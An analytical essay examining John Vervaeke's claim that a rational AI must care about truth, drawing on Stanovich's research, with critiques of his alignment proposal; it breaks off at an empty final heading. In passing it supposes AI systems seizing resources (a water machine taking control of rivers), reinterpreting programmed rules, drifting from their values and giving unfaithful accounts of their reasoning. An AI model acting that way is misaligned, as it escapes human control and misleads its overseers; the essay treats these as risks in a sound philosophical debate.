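# John Vervaeke on whether a rational AI must care about truth and wisdom

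## How Stanovich and Vervaeke separate intelligence from rationality

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, studies intelligence, rationality, wisdom and people's sense that their lives have meaning. Many people know him from his YouTube lecture series, *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. He has set out his views on artificial intelligence in a 2018 talk, the video essay *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023), the *Mentoring the Machines* books with Shawn Coyne, and the May 2025 lecture *What AI Can Never Be*.

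Vervaeke holds that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still irrational. To be rational, he says, it would have to care about truth, correct its own self-deception and accept that it is finite. He concludes that people should bring AI systems to care about what is true, good and beautiful rather than try to control them with programmed rules. His argument is relevant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want.

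Vervaeke's argument depends on the claim that intelligence and rationality are different. He takes most of that claim from Keith Stanovich, an emeritus professor of applied psychology at the same university, but alters it.

### Stanovich's account

Stanovich explained to Jamie Hale in *Rationality Quotient* (2016) that rationality comes in two kinds. Epistemic rationality is how well a person's beliefs fit the world. Instrumental rationality is behaving so as to get what one most wants, given one's resources. Instrumental rationality depends on epistemic rationality because plans based on false beliefs usually fail.

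Intelligence is narrower than rationality, and is roughly what IQ tests measure. Stanovich thinks the tests measure something real, and he doesn't want to widen the concept of intelligence. He objects to the expectation that intelligent people will also have good judgment. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for the failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence.

A 2009 profile of Stanovich in University of Toronto Magazine illustrates the failure with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 per cent of people get this wrong, usually by answering that nobody can tell without knowing whether Anne is married. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is unmarried, married Jack is looking at her. Most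 people can work this out when told to consider all the possibilities, but they don't bother to consider them unprompted.

Stanovich explains the result by dividing the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind does slow, effortful reasoning, and IQ tests measure its power. The reflective mind decides when a quick response will do and when to call on the algorithmic mind. A person whose reflective mind accepts the quick response will fail the puzzle about Anne, even if their algorithmic mind is strong enough to solve it.

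IQ tests don't catch this, and in an interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich attributed that to how test designers write the questions. Most IQ items contain no tempting wrong answer, and the instructions try to remove any doubt about what the problem is, so the test-taker rarely has to notice that a first impression is misleading. People have to do this more often in everyday life, particularly when others, such as advertisers, have arranged the cues for their own benefit.

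In this account, rationality also depends on "mindware", the learned rules, strategies and beliefs that a person reasons with. An intelligent person may never have learned basic probability, or may have absorbed a superstition. Rationality also requires active open-mindedness, an idea Stanovich takes from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. It is a trained habit of looking for biases in one's own thinking and working against them, for example by seeking evidence against a favourite belief.

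Stanovich also distinguishes thin from broad rationality. Under a thin theory, people are rational if they act effectively on their goals and beliefs, whatever those are. A smoker who wants a cigarette and finds the cheapest shop meets that standard. Under a broad theory, the goals and beliefs are also evaluated, so it matters whether the smoker endorses the craving or would rather be without it. In his book *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich argued that some of our goals do little for us and instead serve our genes, or ideas that spread because they are catchy. He told Kaufman that we have to step back from our goals and criticize them to find out which are our own. People in AI safety often mean thin rationality when they call an agent rational, whereas Vervaeke nearly always means something broad.

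### What the correlations show

Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). The test has 20 scored subtests. Some test for epistemic errors such as overconfidence or ignoring base rates, others test for instrumental errors such as inconsistent preferences, and four measure harmful mindware. Stanovich gave Hale the correlations between individual subtests and intelligence. The last column gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other statistically accounts for.

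| Component | Correlation with intelligence | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, reflection versus intuition, financial literacy | around .50 or higher | about 25% or more |
| Avoiding overconfidence | .38 | 14% |
| Evaluating arguments without myside bias | .38 | 14% |
| Avoiding belief in conspiracies | .34 | 12% |
| Resisting framing effects | .28 | 8% |
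| Working out expected value | .21 | 4% |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | .06 | under 1% |

In *What is Rationality?*, episode 41 of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke puts the relationship between intelligence and performance on reasoning tasks at "at best 0.3". A correlation of 0.3 means that intelligence explains 9 per cent of the variance, not 30 per cent. Explaining 30 per cent would require a correlation of about .55, which fits probabilistic reasoning and not much else in the table.

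Vervaeke's figure is low for some subtests and high for others, but it is probably too low for rationality as a whole. Adding up many imperfect measures cancels some of the noise in each, so a total score can correlate with intelligence much more strongly than its parts do. Suppose that each of twenty subtests correlates .35 with intelligence and .20 with every other subtest. The correlation of their sum with intelligence is then 20 × .35 divided by the square root of (20 + 20 × 19 × .20), or about .71, so intelligence accounts for about half the variance in the total score. If the subtests correlate .30 with one another, the result is about .60, or 37 per cent of the variance. Kaufman reported a broadly similar result from his own analyses, a "very strong correlation" between a general factor of intelligence and a general factor of rationality.

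Stanovich replied to Kaufman that there is no general factor of rationality that could correlate with anything. He compared rationality to life stress, which researchers define by adding up divorce, job loss, illness and bereavement. A death in the family raises the total without making divorce more likely, and nobody assumes that a single hidden factor causes all four. He called the composite rationality score he once constructed one of his greatest regrets.

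This is awkward for Vervaeke, whose argument in episode 41 relies on the opposite reading. He says there that people's errors on different reasoning tasks correlate strongly enough to suggest a general factor of reasoning. The data partly support him. According to one reader's notes on the book, *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a short test of probabilistic, statistical and scientific reasoning correlates .79 with the rest of the CART. But much of that correlation could arise because both depend on intelligence, in which case it would do little to support separating rationality from intelligence.

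The best evidence that intelligence and rationality are separate comes from particular biases, such as myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*, reporting a talk by Stanovich, describes a study in which American volunteers would ban a dangerous car from the road if it was German, but judged American cars with the same safety record less critically. Stanovich told Kaufman that the tendency to show myside bias is "totally uncorrelated with intelligence". The .38 in the table seems to conflict with this, probably because the CART's argument subtest measures skill at judging arguments, which partly depends on intelligence, while experiments like the one with the cars measure how far people's standards shift when their own side is at stake.

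As Stanovich described it in Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, his 2012 study similarly found no sign that cognitive ability reduces the bias blind spot, people's belief that biases affect others more than themselves. He added that the finding might hold only for university samples, where the narrow range of intelligence shrinks correlations.

So intelligence helps a good deal with some kinds of rational thinking and hardly at all with others. This is enough to support the claim that a person can be highly intelligent and badly irrational, but not Vervaeke's stronger claim that intelligence is "necessary, but nowhere near sufficient" for rationality, because a correlation can't establish that anything is necessary. We also can't infer much from differences among humans about a machine whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

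### How intelligence produces self-deception

To explain why intelligence leaves people exposed in this way, Vervaeke starts with a dispute over the reasoning experiments. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak objected that psychologists were judging people against formal logic and probability theory, standards that no finite mind could apply throughout its life. Even checking thirty beliefs for consistency by brute force means going through more than a billion combinations of true and false, so a real thinker has to pick out the implications worth checking.

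Stanovich and West accepted the point about limits but said that intelligence is the ability to cope with them. If rationality were only that same ability, people's intelligence scores should nearly match their reasoning scores, but they don't. Vervaeke accepts this reply and calls the ability "relevance realization", the process by which an agent finds the relevant information while ignoring nearly everything else. He uses "intelligence" to mean the general problem-solving ability that this process makes possible.

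Vervaeke does not think the process can consist of following rules. His example in the essay *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing* is the rule "be kind". Kindness to a child, a student and a stranger calls for different behaviour, and any further rule about which behaviour suits which person would need rules for its own application, so at some point a person has to rely on skilled judgment.

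The same essay gives an everyday example of relevance. A person who hears that today will be windy draws different conclusions depending on whether they plan to sail, fly a kite or stay in and watch films. Nobody first lists everything that wind implies and then crosses out the useless items.

Vervaeke's sailor example can be extended to a case where she has promised her friends a day on the water, so the steady breeze stands out as good news. She barely registers the gusts forecast for the afternoon and doesn't think of the worn rope she noticed last month. She reasons well from the facts she considers, but her wish to go helped choose them. This selectivity endangers her, but she can't solve the problem by attending to everything, because then she would never leave the dock.

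Vervaeke says that the processes that make us adaptive also make us prone to self-deception, because when we judge some things relevant we also judge others irrelevant, and those judgments can be wrong. He made the same point on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), adding that this makes wisdom necessary.

The argument is convincing as an account of error, since any agent that must ignore most of the available information will sometimes ignore the wrong part. Self-deception takes more than error, because a thermostat in a draughty corner misreads the room without deceiving itself. Vervaeke explains self-deception through salience, arguing that some information grips us so strongly that we stop asking whether it is real. The sailor stops asking because she wants to go. His account of AI has to address whether an agent with no wishes of its own could deceive itself or could only be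 mistaken.

Vervaeke's claim is about a mechanism that intelligent agents share, and it does not imply that cleverer people deceive themselves more. The correlations in the table point the other way, though often weakly. More intelligence may well improve the filter, but it cannot remove the need for one.

### Where Vervaeke leaves Stanovich, and what he means by wisdom

Both men define rationality largely as correcting such errors. For Vervaeke, it is the reliable and systematic overcoming of self-deception in a way that also helps a person flourish. "Reliable" means that certainty isn't required, and "systematic" means across the many areas of a person's life, whereas a tennis player's or a lawyer's expertise is limited to one area.

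Stanovich and Vervaeke disagree about the remedy. As Vervaeke presents him in *Intelligence, Rationality, and Wisdom*, episode 42 of the series, Stanovich sees active open-mindedness as protection for slow reasoning against a fast system that leaps to conclusions. For example, if lily pads double daily and cover a pond on day 20, the fast system leaps to the conclusion that they covered half of it on day 10, and slow reasoning has to correct this to day 19. Vervaeke agrees, but thinks leaping also produces insight, so someone who suppressed every leap would lose the good ones too. He cites a 1996 study by Baker-Sennett and Ceci in which people watched a pattern fill in dot by dot and guessed what it would become. Those who guessed correctly from few dots were also better at insight problems.

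Vervaeke therefore adds mindfulness as a second trained habit. It quiets deliberate reasoning so that a person can see a problem afresh. He thinks this matters most in settings like therapy, where people often try to argue their way out of problems that their arguing sustains. Rationality then involves balancing the two habits, and the right balance depends on the task. His disagreement with Stanovich may be smaller than he suggests. Stanovich told Kaufman that the vast majority of the fast system's individual outputs are rational, and that his field had spent decades undoing the impression that he thought otherwise. But unlike Stanovich, Vervaeke makes insight part of rationality.

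Vervaeke also thinks that rationality depends on how people relate to their own minds. In episode 42, he supports this with an experiment in which the psychologist Carol Dweck praised some schoolchildren for being clever and others for their effort and skill. The children praised for being clever later did worse on problems no harder than the first set, and 40 per cent of them misreported their results to a stranger. The study supports his point about self-deception only indirectly, because it shows children lying to someone else. But it suggests that caring about looking intelligent can make people use their intelligence less well.

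Wisdom comes above rationality in this scheme. Rationality is intelligence applied to improving how a person uses intelligence, and Vervaeke suggests that the core of wisdom is rationality applied to improving rationality. He admits that not everyone agrees. In the essay, he says that wisdom reduces the foolishness of self-deception and strengthens an agent's connection to the world. He sharply separates it from knowledge, which only cures ignorance.

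Stanovich has said little about what this implies for machines. When Kaufman asked whether AI worried him as an existential threat, he pointed to a 2024 paper by Tubert and Tiehen, *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*, which builds on *The Robot's Rebellion*. People can evaluate their own desires and sometimes make choices that change what they most deeply value. If humanlike intelligence requires that capacity, a truly humanlike AI would have it too, and might change its own values. Stanovich concluded that true human AI "will necessarily entail value misalignment". The argument shows only that such an AI could become misaligned, not that it will. Even so, this is a problem for Vervaeke, who wants machines that are rational in the broad sense. A machine that can criticize its own goals could give up good ones as well as bad ones, unless something such as a care for truth guided the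 revision.

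## Why Vervaeke holds that a rational agent must care about truth

Vervaeke would not call an agent rational if it did not care about truth, because he treats that care as part of rationality. He has made this argument in pieces over several years, mostly aloud. Put together, the pieces form four premises and a conclusion.

1. Any agent with general intelligence will deceive itself.
2. Correcting self-deception takes reflection on one's own thinking.
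3. An agent will do this reliably only if it values how it thinks as well as what it concludes.
4. To value how one thinks, as a way of getting things right, is to care about truth.
5. Therefore a rational agent must care about truth.

The first premise, which comes from relevance realization, is that an agent that ignores nearly everything will sometimes ignore something it needs. Vervaeke said on Into the Impossible, the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, that this is hard to correct because when people try to intervene in their own thinking, the mind can reorganize itself around the correction. This is why knowing that one should stop smoking does so little good.

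He takes the third premise from Stanovich. In *Wisdom and Rationality*, episode 40 of his lecture series, he illustrates it with a type of experiment in which researchers identify a person's strong belief, such as that abortion is wrong. They show the person a valid argument against the belief and a bad argument for it, and ask which is good. Many people pick the bad one. Yet people readily agree that they should judge an argument separately from its conclusion, and Vervaeke points out that if nobody could do this, no argument could change anyone's mind. He concludes that a rational person has to care about the process of thinking for its own sake.

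The experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because it shows just that people can know a rule and still fail to apply it. Caring about the process might lead them to apply it, but so might a checklist or a colleague who looks for mistakes. The difference matters for machines because engineers know how to give a machine a checklist but not how to make it care.

### How the argument developed

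In the abstract for *Why the Creation of A.I. Requires the Cultivation of Wisdom* (2018), a talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, Vervaeke argued that self-deception results from the mental shortcuts that any cognitive agent uses, and that these shortcuts often reinforce one another. As AI becomes more general, machines become capable of the same self-deceptive patterns. People may also build their own biases into machines without noticing. He warned that magnifying intelligence may also magnify the capacity for self-deception.

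This claim is stronger than the first premise, and the correlations between intelligence and rational thinking don't support it. It would be easier to defend the claim that a more powerful system does more damage with the same mistake.

In 2018, Vervaeke's remedy was that people trying to create general AI should cultivate wisdom in themselves and their communities. In his 2023 video essay, he also asked what the machines would need. He summarized that essay in early 2024 on Ken Lowry's YouTube channel, Climbing Mount Sophia, in a conversation with the philosopher D. C. Schindler and Jonathan Pageau. He said that rationality requires caring about the truth, as well as something like metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), something like working memory, and perhaps consciousness. In his view, an agent wants to correct its self-deception because it doesn't want its agency undermined.

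That last reason is too weak to support the conclusion. An agent that wants truth only to protect its own agency has a reason to get some things right, such as whether a bridge will hold. But it has no reason to care about truths that don't affect it, and it may be better off believing a few comforting falsehoods. Vervaeke wants an agent closer to a scientist who would rather know the truth even when it is useless or unwelcome.

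He also thinks that a machine couldn't become rational alone. According to the blog post *an interesting video about implications* (2023), he describes reason in the essay as a way people bind themselves to one another to stay bound to the world. On Climbing Mount Sophia, he drew on Hegel to argue that machines would need a culture, because they would have to recognize one another as thinkers to produce norms of self-correction.

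In the 2025 lecture, Vervaeke titled the chapter on this subject "Caring About How You Care: The Core of Rationality". The title extends the third premise. Since what an agent cares about partly determines what it notices, it has to examine what it cares about as well as how it reasons.

### His verdict on language models

Vervaeke told Schindler and Pageau that companies were building machines that would be "highly intelligent and highly irrational", and that we already have them. He said that language models confabulate, lie and hallucinate, and don't care that they are doing so. Lying fits this description less well than the other two, because a liar usually has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a system can make things up without any regard for whether they are true.

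Elsewhere in the same conversation, Vervaeke gave a lower assessment of language models' intelligence, denying that they had general intelligence in any measurable sense. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests predict one another, so someone who does well in mathematics will probably do well in reading comprehension. Vervaeke said this wasn't true of language models, which could score in the top tenth on a law exam and still fail to write a philosophy essay that was good by Canadian eleventh-grade standards.

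The comparison doesn't work as it stands. Spearman's finding is about how scores vary across many people, so one person with a very uneven profile doesn't refute it. To test whether it holds for language models, researchers would have to give many models the same tests and see whether the ones that do well on some also do well on others.

According to the description of the 2025 lecture, Vervaeke now accepts that models like ChatGPT show "forms of generalized intelligence". His view may not have changed much, because one of the lecture's chapters is called "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization". He still says that the models lack embodiment and caring. His argument about rationality doesn't depend on their being unintelligent, and it becomes more worrying if they are very capable.

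### Why he thinks caring requires autopoiesis

The argument so far leaves open whether a language model could care about truth. Vervaeke concludes that it could not by adding the premise that only autopoietic (self-producing) things can care about anything.

He explained this on Into the Impossible by comparing a fire with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Both are self-organizing, meaning that nothing outside them arranges their parts. But a fire does nothing to find fuel or avoid rain. A paramecium moves towards food and away from poison, so it seeks out the conditions that keep it alive. Things can therefore go well or badly for the paramecium, and some information matters to it. Vervaeke thinks a very rudimentary kind of pleasure starts here.

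Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues give a fuller version in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They say that organisms live in a "large world", where problems are ill-defined and clues are scarce or misleading. An algorithm operates in a "small world", where its designers have already fixed, explicitly or implicitly, what can count as a problem. Before an organism can reason about anything, it has to work out what is relevant, which turns part of the large world into a small one.

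What is relevant to an organism depends on what it is trying to do. If nothing is good or bad for a thing, they argue, nothing can be relevant to it. A machine has only the purposes people give it, but an organism has goals of its own because it will die unless it keeps rebuilding itself. This gives the organism a minimal standard of right and wrong action, by which the right thing to do is what keeps it alive.

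This is a reasonable account of why a paramecium has a stake in its surroundings, but a paramecium doesn't care about truth. To explain how humans came to care about it, Vervaeke compares care to the tongue, which did not originally evolve for speech but is now used for it. In the same way, he says, humans now use the ability to care about food and danger to care about what is true, good and beautiful. He adds that this takes a sense of self, which even fairly intelligent animals such as cats and dogs probably lack.

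The comparison explains how humans could have come to care about truth, but it doesn't show that this is the only way. Computers speak without tongues, and an AI might likewise come to care about truth by another route. *An interesting video about implications* raises a more basic doubt, that people use words like "autopoiesis" and "emergence" as stand-ins for things they don't understand. That criticism is too harsh on the contrast with the fire, which is clear enough. It is fairer of the later steps, which don't make clear how a need to stay alive becomes a wish to know.

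### Whether a machine could ever care

Vervaeke doesn't rule out machines that care, despite the title of the 2025 lecture, *What AI Can Never Be*. When Schindler's questions turned to whether machines could get beyond predicting from what people have already said, he answered "not with the LLMs as they are". He told Keating that "in principle" people could make machines with the kinds of knowing that current ones lack. Such a machine would have to be autopoietic, but it wouldn't need a brain like ours or our evolutionary history. He says some of his graduate students are trying to build chemical systems that sustain themselves and also solve problems.

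Jaeger and colleagues could count something that people built as an organism if it really kept making itself. Their claim that only organisms, and not "algorithms or other machines", are true agents sounds more absolute, but they define machines as the physical implementations of algorithms, and something that kept making itself would not be a machine in that sense.

Vervaeke holds that no program can care, however well people train it, but that an artificial living thing might. A bigger language model therefore wouldn't be enough, and neither would a language model in a robot body, unless the body maintained itself as a cell does. He allows that the attempt might fail, in which case we would have learned that there is something special about us.

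### Can monitoring replace caring?

A functionalist, who thinks mental states are defined by what they do, would reject the third premise. On this view, self-correction requires error signals and something that monitors them, but no feeling of concern.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues give the functionalist a detailed proposal in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026). They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that can't be solved by calculation, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, produce candidate answers. An agent uses metacognitive strategies to manage the others by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies and checking whether the result is plausible. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior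 colleague because she realizes that he knows more about the patient's history.

They suggest several ways to build this into AI, none of which requires feeling. A model could pause whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold, then try again or seek outside verification. A separate "auditor" could look for inconsistencies in the model's answers. The system could also learn to trust a source less each time it led the system into error.

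The authors agree with much of Vervaeke's diagnosis, but they treat the problem as a missing skill, while he calls it an absence of care. They say that current models often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and have trouble judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They also worry that training usually rewards the answer and not the reasoning, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. This is close to Vervaeke's point about valuing the process. They propose rewarding a model only when it gets both the strategy and the answer right.

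Mathematics is the functionalist's strongest example. AI models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean doesn't care about truth, but it rejects invalid steps whatever the attitude of the person or model that wrote them.

But the standard of truth in this case comes from outside the models. Someone also has to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, because Lean can only confirm that the proof establishes that statement. Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, and Vervaeke requires rationality to work across the many areas of an agent's life.

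Vervaeke could reply that a monitor also has limited attention, so it faces the same problem of relevance as the system it monitors. A confidence threshold won't catch errors to which the model assigns high confidence, and an auditor that checks for inconsistency will pass a consistent falsehood. If we add a second auditor to check the first, we have to decide what the second should check for. Vervaeke could argue that only an agent with something at stake can tell which errors matter.

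I don't think this is enough to defend the premise, because people who care about the truth also have limited attention and often miss things. Vervaeke requires only that self-correction be reliable, not perfect. So we need experiments to find out whether caring is more reliable than good monitoring, and the answer could depend on the kind of problem.

Another difficulty for Vervaeke's argument is what self-deception means in a machine. If it means any bias that comes from taking shortcuts, as in the 2018 abstract, then language models have it, but monitoring could in principle correct it. If it means turning away from the truth because one wants something else to be true, then an agent that wants nothing can't deceive itself, so it doesn't need to care about truth to avoid self-deception. His argument is strongest for agents that already want things, such as people.

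### Schindler's objection, and the "pantomime"

Schindler liked the idea that there is no rationality without caring, but he objected to using the word "intelligence" for mere mental power. He suspects that nothing can be intelligent without first being alive. AI researchers look for intelligent behaviour, whereas for Schindler intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting. A living thing has a unity that comes before its parts and relates them to one another. It gets that unity from a parent that already had it, and Schindler doubts that anyone could produce it by assembling parts.

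Vervaeke agreed that there is no intelligence without life, and said he had argued this himself, but he disagreed that people could never create life. He pointed out that only living things could fly until people worked out aerodynamics, and nobody thinks an aeroplane merely simulates flight. He also questioned how special the unity of an organism is, since a human body is made up of vast numbers of living things. When Schindler asked whether a living machine could reproduce, Vervaeke replied that he had heard no argument that this was impossible in principle.

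The aeroplane example is a good answer to Schindler, but it also supports the functionalist. Vervaeke noted that in birds and insects the same mechanism provides both lift and propulsion, and that engineers made progress when they discovered they could separate the two. Perhaps caring about oneself and caring about truth also go together in animals but don't have to in machines.

Vervaeke's agreement with Schindler that there is no intelligence without life creates another problem. If language models aren't alive, then they aren't intelligent, and he can't also call them highly intelligent and highly irrational. He himself calls what they do a "pantomime" of intelligence. He says their sense of relevance comes from people, who have already put it into the patterns of language, the organization of the internet and the human feedback used in training. If rationality means correcting the problems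 that intelligence produces, something without intelligence would be neither rational nor irrational.

The two claims are consistent if we separate two senses of "intelligent". Language models are intelligent in their performance, since they solve many kinds of problem. But they don't solve them for themselves, so in Vervaeke's stricter sense they only imitate intelligence. He makes nearly the same distinction between simulating intelligence and having it.

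But this repair weakens his case. The evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee rationality comes from people, who are intelligent in both senses, so it may not apply to systems that are intelligent in only the looser one. And if performance is enough to make a model intelligent in the looser sense, it is presumably also enough to make it rational in the looser sense. A model that reliably caught and corrected its own errors would then count as rational in that sense, whether or not it cared about truth.

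### What the failures of current models show about caring

Current models don't meet even that looser standard. They make up answers, and Johnson and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' explanations don't faithfully describe the reasoning behind their answers, even when people prompt them to reason step by step or reflect on their thinking.

Indifference to truth would explain such failures, but other explanations fit equally well. Training may have rewarded answers that sounded confident. The models may be unable to observe their own reasoning, which would be a failure of skill. People often give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning too, including some who care a great deal about the truth.

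Prompting can help with some of this. According to Johnson and colleagues, asking a model "could you be wrong?" leads it to draw on information from its training about possible errors and biases. An agent that cared about truth might still need asking, since conscientious people rely on reminders too. The prompt's effect suggests that developers can get a model to look for its own errors without first creating artificial life. Vervaeke expects costly failures to push companies towards machines that care, but cheap fixes like this prompt will weaken that incentive for as long as they work.

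A more informative test would measure whether a model keeps checking its work on unfamiliar problems when checking takes a lot of effort and nobody will reward it. Success would be good evidence that the model was rational in the functionalist's sense. It wouldn't persuade Vervaeke that the model cared, because the model still wouldn't be keeping itself alive. His claim that language models don't care therefore depends on the premise about autopoiesis and gets little support from their hallucinations and unfaithful explanations.

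## From accepting its own limits to acting wisely

Vervaeke thinks a machine that cared about truth would become humble, and that as its humility and its capacity to care grew together, it would become wise and compassionate. He gave a short version of this argument in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 04 16* (Vervaeke, 2023), the day before he planned to record his video essay. He said that machines that genuinely cared about truth would realize that their intelligence, however vast it became, was insignificant beside the depths of reality. They would become humble about what they knew, perhaps even reverent, and this would be the basis for their becoming moral. He calls such machines "silicon sages".

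### Why greater power leaves an agent finite

In *John Vervaeke*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vervaeke describes human finitude as "being inherently limited" and points out that the universe can overturn our plans at any moment. An agent is finite because its knowledge, time and power are always small compared with the complexity of the world. He told Schindler and Pageau that machines would be finite too, "no matter how mighty they are".

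Simple arithmetic supports him. Each belief added to a brute-force consistency check doubles the number of combinations. If one machine could check thirty beliefs, a machine a million times faster could check only about fifty in the same time. Better shortcuts would help, but they could still miss something important.

Vervaeke adds that machines will face trade-offs that no amount of intelligence removes. One of his examples is the statistical trade-off between bias and variance. A learning system with rigid assumptions misses real patterns (bias), while a very flexible one mistakes accidents in its data for patterns (variance). Reducing one error tends to increase the other. He also expects growth in intelligence to run into diminishing returns and eventually collapse, as civilizations have.

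Any machine would almost certainly be finite, but it could be tiny compared with reality and still enormous compared with us. People who know how little they understand of the universe still drain marshes without much thought for the frogs. So a machine would need some reason beyond its own limits to be humble towards people.

### Whether humility leads to compassion

Knowing one's limits doesn't settle how to act on them. A machine that runs a city's water supply could know that it can't forecast droughts reliably. It might then consult farmers and engineers and avoid decisions it couldn't reverse, which is the humility Vervaeke hopes for. It might instead hoard water out of caution and leave the farms dry. Or it might take control of the rivers upstream to make the supply more predictable.

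The machine could take the rivers without deceiving itself. Controlling them really would improve its forecasts, and it could know that the forecasts would never be certain. Vervaeke could say that the machine deceives itself if it believes control will end its finitude, but it needn't believe that. Caring about truth may even make power more appealing, because power would help the machine get instruments and computers.

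Vervaeke defended the link between humility and care when Pageau objected that sages look nothing like these machines, since wise people are nearly invisible to most of us, while AI has massive power and reach. Vervaeke replied that anyone who grants that machines could far surpass us at solving problems should also grant that they could far surpass us in caring and humility. He said that these can't grow separately once an agent moves from intelligence to rationality.

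The reply shows that such machines are possible, not that they are likely. Care and rationality grow together in Vervaeke's account because he counts care as part of rationality. But he also says that intelligence explains only a minority of the variation in rationality, and even less of the variation in wisdom. If that is right, a machine could become much more intelligent without caring much more. Vervaeke accepts that developers could build such a machine.

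It is harder still to get from caring about truth to caring about people. A researcher who studies a deadly infection might publish the results that count against her own theory, thank the critics who find her mistakes, and admit how little she knows. She might also infect prisoners without their consent, because that is the quickest way to learn how the disease spreads.

Vervaeke might say that she is deceiving herself about what she is doing to the prisoners. Some cruel people do protect themselves this way, but she doesn't have to. She knows that the prisoners suffer and doesn't mind, and she may record their pain more accurately than anyone else, since it is part of her data.

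A better reply is that Vervaeke wants agents to care about the true, the good and the beautiful, and she cares about only part of this. Schindler put the idea in Platonic terms, saying that if truth in some sense comes from the good, nobody can really know the truth without caring about the good. On that view, the researcher lacks a kind of understanding. But this reply requires assuming concern for others from the start, so compassion no longer follows from a love of truth. The machine's builders would also have to get it to care about the good, and Vervaeke's argument about self-deception doesn't explain how.

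As evidence that the two go together, he points to Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, who combined deep insight with a wish to help and adapted what they said to their listeners. But people remember these three as sages partly because they were compassionate, so it is no surprise that all three were. A fair test would be to select people for their honesty and humility, without looking at how they treated others, and then check whether they were unusually kind. Even a positive result might not apply to machines, because everyone in the sample would have human emotions and a human upbringing.

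### His alignment proposal and its three outcomes

Vervaeke concludes that developers shouldn't try to align machines with human wishes. In the Q&A, he called trying to give them our values a "weird project" that doesn't ultimately make sense. He would have them care about truth for themselves, and would trust that it will be the same for them as for us. He told Schindler and Pageau, more strongly, that people should align the machines to God, in a sense that doesn't require theism, and then not worry about how they will treat us.

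He sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same, because he thinks enlightened beings do that. They might be unable to become enlightened, and people would then learn what is distinctive about themselves and get better at cultivating it. Or they might become enlightened and leave, as the AI companions do in the film *Her*.

Vervaeke thinks leaving is the least likely thing for the machines to do, since he knows of no enlightened beings who behaved that way. The pratyekabuddha of Buddhist tradition is a partial counterexample, awakening alone and not founding a teaching for others. Vervaeke is also too optimistic about machines that fail to become enlightened. We might learn something about ourselves from their failure, but it could equally be the result of poor engineering, and meanwhile we would be living with powerful machines that weren't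 wise.

After Vervaeke listed the possible outcomes, someone in the conversation joked that the machines might ask us to leave. The joke points to an outcome he left out, in which the machines love truth, stay here and have no particular interest in us. If that is possible, "don't worry" is bad advice. Developers who try to make machines follow human wishes at least notice when a machine disregards those wishes.

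### Mentoring and programmed rules

Vervaeke says there are only two ways to influence machines that can change themselves, programming and mentoring. Coyne told Into the Impossible that the title *Mentoring the Machines* came from Vervaeke's comparison of AI to a child, after they considered titles about a war. The notes in *an interesting video about implications* quote Vervaeke's advice from the 2023 essay: "Don't try and code into them rules and values." He wanted people to ask what it would mean for the machines to flourish for themselves.

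Vervaeke objects that rules work only while programmers can control the machine. If it can reorganize its own thinking, it may also reinterpret the rules. A machine ordered never to deceive customers could come to understand "deceive" or "customer" differently. Someone who values honesty has less reason to look for such loopholes.

Mentoring a machine would therefore mean getting it to take on a concern for truth and goodness as its own. On Into the Impossible, Vervaeke said that former students write to him ten or fifteen years later to say they have forgotten most of what he told them, but that he taught them how to think and how to care. He believes they learned this largely from his example. He admits that with children there are "no guarantees".

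Children are also an easier case than machines because they are born able to form attachments, and they stay weak for years, so most of their early mistakes do little damage. Even so, societies keep laws for adults whose upbringing fails. A machine might be powerful long before anyone knew whether the mentoring had worked, so its mentors would still need some rules for it.

Vervaeke also thinks that machines would have to mentor one another. He expects many machines rather than one because the trade-off between bias and variance means that no single way of learning is best for everything. This fits his Hegelian claim that norms of self-correction depend on mutual recognition. A machine on its own could check its conclusions only against its own judgment, but others could point out faults in that judgment.

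This gives a truth-loving machine a reason to respect others, but only those whose criticism it can use. The researcher could respect her fellow scientists for that reason and still infect the prisoners. If machines became much better critics than people, they might respect one another and ignore us, as she ignores the prisoners' opinions.

### Why people would have to become wiser first

Vervaeke says people would have to become wiser before any of this could happen. A child becomes intelligent if people feed it, talk to it and don't traumatize it. Intelligence is therefore common, and developers have had plenty of examples to copy. People have to cultivate rationality and wisdom deliberately, and he doubts that many AI developers have much of either. He wants wiser people to act as role models, and a wiser internet for machines to learn from. He finds the shortage of role models hopeful,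 because developers who want wise machines will have to do something about it.

Vervaeke concedes that people may decide not to build wise machines. Schindler also worried that people will adapt themselves to machines. As AI designs more of our homes, menus and music, we could pick up habits of heartlessness from it without noticing, and so get worse at mentoring just when we need to be good at it.

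### Pageau's objections

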